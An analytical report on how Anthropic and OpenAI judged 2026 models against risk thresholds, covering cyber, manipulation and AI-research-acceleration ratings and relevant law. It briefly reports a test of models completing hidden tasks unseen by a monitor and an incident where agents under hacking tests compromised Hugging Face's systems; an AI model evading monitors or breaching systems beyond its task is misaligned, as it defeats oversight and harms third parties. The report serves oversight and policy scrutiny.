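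Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1 despite a worse test result and somewhat weaker alignment evidence. In LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1's best success rate was 22%, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview against an older monitor. Anthropic judged that its stronger current monitoring partly offset the increase. The alignment evidence was weaker because Anthropic had less experience of using Mythos 5.1 internally than it had with Mythos 5 at the time of the August assessment.

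Anthropic responded less cautiously to the result of the influence test. A version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2 of its harmful manipulation scale, which describes models that can run deceptive influence campaigns with little human help. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

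Both objections to the test are reasonable, but similar objections apply to the CB-1 tests. Anthropic treated the model as having the CB-1 capability because it couldn't rule it out, yet left the model outside Tier 2 because it couldn't confirm the manipulation capability. The cost rule could justify this difference if overlooking a crossed manipulation threshold did less damage than overlooking a biological one, or if success against simulated people is very weak evidence of success against real ones. In its summary of the result, Anthropic gives only the weakness of the test as its reason, but a weak test leaves the probability uncertain and doesn't show that it is low.

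### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI made a provisional judgement about GPT-6 Astra that later evidence confirmed. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it was used as an agent, including during training.

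Under the framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this version too, and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in both and built attacks that took control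 of the computer.

The safeguards delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which agents being tested on hacking tasks compromised Hugging Face's systems. When Astra launched on September 3, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks with no direct connection to security. C represents these drawbacks, and OpenAI accepted some of them before it had established that the model was Critical.

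OpenAI's response did not fully follow its written policy. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, the company paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. Its September post describes the safeguards it considers sufficient for Astra but does not mention an updated framework. Readers therefore have no earlier standard for judging whether OpenAI's response was enough.

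In the same week, Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cybersecurity tiers, though it described the model as getting closer to the higher one, Tier 2. This rating is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the companies use different criteria. Tier 2 requires complete autonomy, new offensive methods and the ability to adapt and persist in a target's systems, while OpenAI's Critical level requires only one of its two conditions. The models' abilities may also differ. Mythos 5.1 captured an average of 11.8 of 16 stages on ExploitBench in a single uninterrupted attempt, but OpenAI may have used different settings, and contamination may have inflated OpenAI's result.

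The labels had less effect on what the public could do with the models. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5.1 that block potentially harmful cybersecurity work, usually by passing it to a weaker model. Both companies restricted public access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities, one after finding that its model had crossed a threshold and the other after finding that its model had not.

### What the law requires

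The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses uncertainty most directly. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk and must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. They must also explain the margin in a report on the model and describe the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

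The Code does not set the size of the margin. A developer could satisfy the Code with a margin in test scores, in time or in the strength of its safeguards. Leaving the size open avoids the false precision of the sixfold buffer, but it means a regulator has to judge each explanation individually.

US state laws require disclosure but don't set a particular safety margin. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, and review those assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks. A developer would have to describe its rule whether it treated a capability as present until ruled out or only once proven.

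These laws have still changed what developers assess. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cybersecurity or manipulation, but the document Anthropic wrote to comply with the California and EU rules sets tiers for both.

### Judgement without a stated decision rule

Critics of these policies object mainly to how developers reach their decisions. A developer runs many tests and forms an overall view of the results, without having said beforehand which results would have led to a different view. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's rewritten policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the safeguards sections of OpenAI's policy specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little.

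The CB-2 decision illustrates the critics' concern. Mythos 5.1 passed marks Anthropic had set in advance, and Anthropic then based its conclusion on four weaknesses it identified through expert review. It had already cited two of them as disqualifying when it released Mythos 5, so outsiders had some notice. But the other two came from the new round of testing, and Anthropic doesn't say how much improvement in any of the four would change its conclusion. If a later model produced new ideas but still misreported papers, nobody outside the company could predict how Anthropic would classify it.

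This matters because the people who make the judgement work for a company that wants to release the model, which can influence them even if they are honest. With enough tests, some results will always favour release, and a team that chooses which ones to emphasise after seeing them can reach the answer it hoped for without noticing. The precautionary decisions on Opus 4 and Astra suggest that this hasn't happened every time, but they don't show that the next decision will be cautious, or that a less careful developer with the same freedom would act the same way.

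Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance in 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench supports this argument. Once OpenAI suspected contamination, a rule based on that score would have relied on a test OpenAI no longer trusted. OpenAI needed the freedom to build a new test, and in this case its judgement led to the stricter rating.

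Combining weak evidence also takes judgement. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% probability that a model has crossed a threshold, and three tests each give a result that is twice as likely if the model has crossed it as if it has not. If the tests are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%. If all three share a flaw that makes them equivalent to one test, the odds rise only to 2:9, or 18%. Someone who knows how the tests work has to judge which case applies, because no formula can settle it.

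The costs determine whether the answer matters. With a break-even point of 5%, safeguards are justified at either probability, so the experts don't need to resolve their disagreement. With a break-even point of 25%, which corresponds to L = 3C, the decision depends on the answer. A developer can state the break-even point, or at least the relative costs behind it, before the results come in, even though estimating p requires expert judgement. Critics could then dispute the costs and the evidence separately.

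A developer could also require safeguards whenever a test result exceeds a published threshold, and let experts add safeguards on other evidence but not waive them. Faulty tests, such as the DNA test that Anthropic plans to retire, would then sometimes lead to safeguards on a harmless model, so this option makes sense mainly where C is small.

Outside review is a third possible check, but Anthropic's policy requires it only in narrow cases. A periodic risk report needs an external reviewer if it both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits from its public version information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust that oversees the company can request a review in other cases. A decision like the one on CB-2 therefore does not automatically go to an outside reviewer.

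## A disputed case: Anthropic's twofold acceleration threshold

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 after judging that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. The next day, in a filing for its share offering, the company wrote that it had met that threshold. Much of the evidence is an estimate with a published confidence interval, so outsiders can check more of the reasoning than for the biological thresholds.

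The threshold exists because AI that speeds up AI development could produce dangerous capabilities before the developer has safeguards for them. A model reaches it if it can fully automate Anthropic's research or if it doubles the company's pace. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of Mythos 5.2 accelerated its "aggregate AI R&D progress by a factor of 2". The policy applies when Anthropic would "observe or expect" this acceleration, so a forecast can be enough.

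### From test scores to a rate of progress

Anthropic measures its pace of progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. The best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

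A line through the scores of successive models has a slope, in points per year. The acceleration estimate is a ratio of two slopes:

a = (slope since October 2025) / (slope before October 2025)

Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, gives an example in which the index's yearly rise doubles from 15 points to 30. The real figures seem close to these. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, put the recent slope at 29 points a year, and dividing that by an acceleration of 1.9 gives about 15 for the earlier slope. By Mowshowitz's rule of thumb, a gain of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task, though this can hold only for tasks the model usually fails. At these slopes, a five-point gain used to take about four months and now takes about two.

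A one-time jump can look like a change of slope. Suppose the index rose by 30 points in a year, but 6 of those points came from a single move to a larger kind of model. The slope would then be 24 points a year, only 1.6 times the old one, and only that part of the rise would continue. Anthropic had previously described the arrival of its Mythos models as a one-time jump. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, it wrote that a change of slope now fitted the scores better. But dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fitted well. There are too few models to distinguish between these explanations with much confidence.

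### The estimates of autumn 2026

| Source | Estimated acceleration | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 | not reported |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 | not reported |
| METR, November 5 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9 | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

The first two figures come from thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic sped up between the two reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of the unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

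METR had unusual access to Anthropic, where its staff worked from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR's overall judgement was looser than its interval. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

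In return for the access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though METR could still publish its main conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Readers can examine the slope estimate fairly closely, but they cannot check much of the evidence about its causes.

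### The chance that the true figure exceeds two

For the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, presumably on redrawn data, and 32 of the refits gave an acceleration of 2 or more. A reader can make a similar calculation from the published interval by treating the logarithm of the acceleration as normally distributed. A 95% interval then spans 3.92 standard deviations:

s = (ln 2.28 − ln 1.62) / 3.92 = 0.087

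z = (ln 2 − ln 1.88) / 0.087 = 0.71

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 0.71 standard deviations about 24% of the time. The same calculation with METR's wider interval gives 37%.

Anthropic's count of 32% is higher than 24% because its estimate lies below the midpoint of its interval. On the logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1.62 and 2.28 is 1.92, and centring the curve there raises the chance to 32%. METR's estimate is further below its interval's midpoint of 2.05, and centring the curve there raises its figure from 37% to 56%. The choice of centre therefore determines whether METR's interval makes a doubling more or less likely than not.

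These percentages describe how much the fitted ratio varies under one way of analysing the data, which is not strictly the probability that Anthropic's pace has doubled. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who started from that view should give doubling a lower probability than the interval alone suggests.

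### How much of the acceleration counts

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.2 concerns acceleration caused by using AI, while the slope ratio measures acceleration from any cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone has multiplied the pace by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

For AI's contribution to reach 2, the total would have to reach 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25. The chances then fall a good deal.

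| Chance of a doubling | Mythos 5.2 interval | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|
| From all causes, centred on the estimate | 24% | 37% |
| From all causes, centred on the interval's midpoint | 32% | 56% |
| From AI alone at 80%, centred on the estimate | 2% | 14% |
| From AI alone at 80%, centred on the interval's midpoint | 4% | 28% |

The 80% figure therefore matters more than the sampling error, at least for the narrower interval, and it is much less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it relied partly on interviews for the rest of its assessment. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. An individual's speedup doesn't translate directly into a speedup for the company, since researchers may still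 have to wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic's change of slope in late 2025 may instead reflect a shift to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which OpenAI made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI's models had a similar change of slope in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that change.

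METR's results are consistent with this. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR gave two possible explanations for the gap, that Anthropic's earlier figures had been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR also thinks non-AI causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. If nostalgebraist is right, AI's share could be well below 80%.

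Other considerations suggest that AI's effect on research could be larger than the scores indicate. Researchers already used AI during the baseline period, so comparing today's pace with that period understates the difference from research without AI. There is also a delay, as dprkay notes, between a model becoming available and its effects appearing. Scores up to Model 4 mostly reflect work that researchers did with the help of earlier models, so if Model 4 is speeding up research now, the results will appear in the scores of its successors.

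The index also mainly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Models may be improving more slowly at choosing research directions or noticing flawed experiments. If so, doubling the slope would not double the overall pace of research. METR says its estimate may be too high for this reason, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It also warns that the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

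### The case for and against crossing the threshold

Anthropic's best estimate for Mythos 5.2 was below twofold, even before subtracting acceleration from other causes. METR tested an early version of Model 3 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but was not certain. It found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. According to Anthropic, the model also solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks that each represented about a month of unpublished academic work.

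Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic could not confidently deny a doubling when its own interval included 2 and almost a third of its refits reached 2. Mowshowitz argued that if the threshold is 2, the company had not ruled out crossing it and should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed it. The blog also reports that the version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to stay below the threshold, but offered no direct evidence.

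The two sides use different standards of proof. A 24% or 32% chance of a doubling is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it did not believe one had occurred, but it is too high to rule one out, which was the standard Anthropic had applied to biological risk from Claude Opus 4. By the cost rule, a chance of that size would justify precautions unless they cost at least a third as much as the harm they prevent. The argument about causes helps Anthropic more than the point estimate does, because it could lower the chance to a few per cent. But that argument depends on the 80% figure, and Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence needed to check it.

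METR had already criticised Anthropic's assessments in this area twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially without fully automating it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also wrote that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way.

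Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading its report alongside Anthropic's policy. It looked to her as though Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### The share-offering filing and its consequences

In the filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current ones. It also acknowledged that it had failed to identify significant accelerations until after they had happened, and might do so again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic may soon reach the threshold and had not found any current model to be past it. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the filing, however, Anthropic states more firmly that it has made "a determination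 that we have met this threshold".

The system card and the filing can both be right if the card addressed only the effect Mythos 5.2 was having on Anthropic's research at the time. But the policy also counts expected acceleration, so an assessment of the observed effect could not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold. The company had good reason to expect more acceleration, because its best estimate was already close to 2, Model 4 was more capable than the model it was releasing, and METR had seen no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. METR was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. How much difference it makes to include expected acceleration depends on how far ahead the company looks, since a developer that expects AI to keep accelerating its research will expect to pass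 any fixed multiple eventually.

The determination came a day after Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2, too late to affect the launch. The model had safeguards against customers misusing it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but these do little to reduce the risk this threshold covers, which concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. Reducing that risk would take measures inside the company, such as closer monitoring of AI agents that do research, better protection of the model's weights, or slower development.

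Anthropic has said little about which of these it will adopt. In the filing, it wrote that it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering policy changes to preserve human control. On November 5, McCandlish, who is also the company's Responsible Scaling Officer according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, promised to publish a report within weeks. The report would cover the speed of progress inside Anthropic, where the company stood in relation to its policy, and new safety and security measures.

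The determination could also trigger the policy's requirement that outsiders review risk reports with important omissions, and the redactions to METR's report suggest that Anthropic would leave out a lot. But because the company based its determination on future models, it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply to Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz expects the requirement to apply to the next Mythos model.
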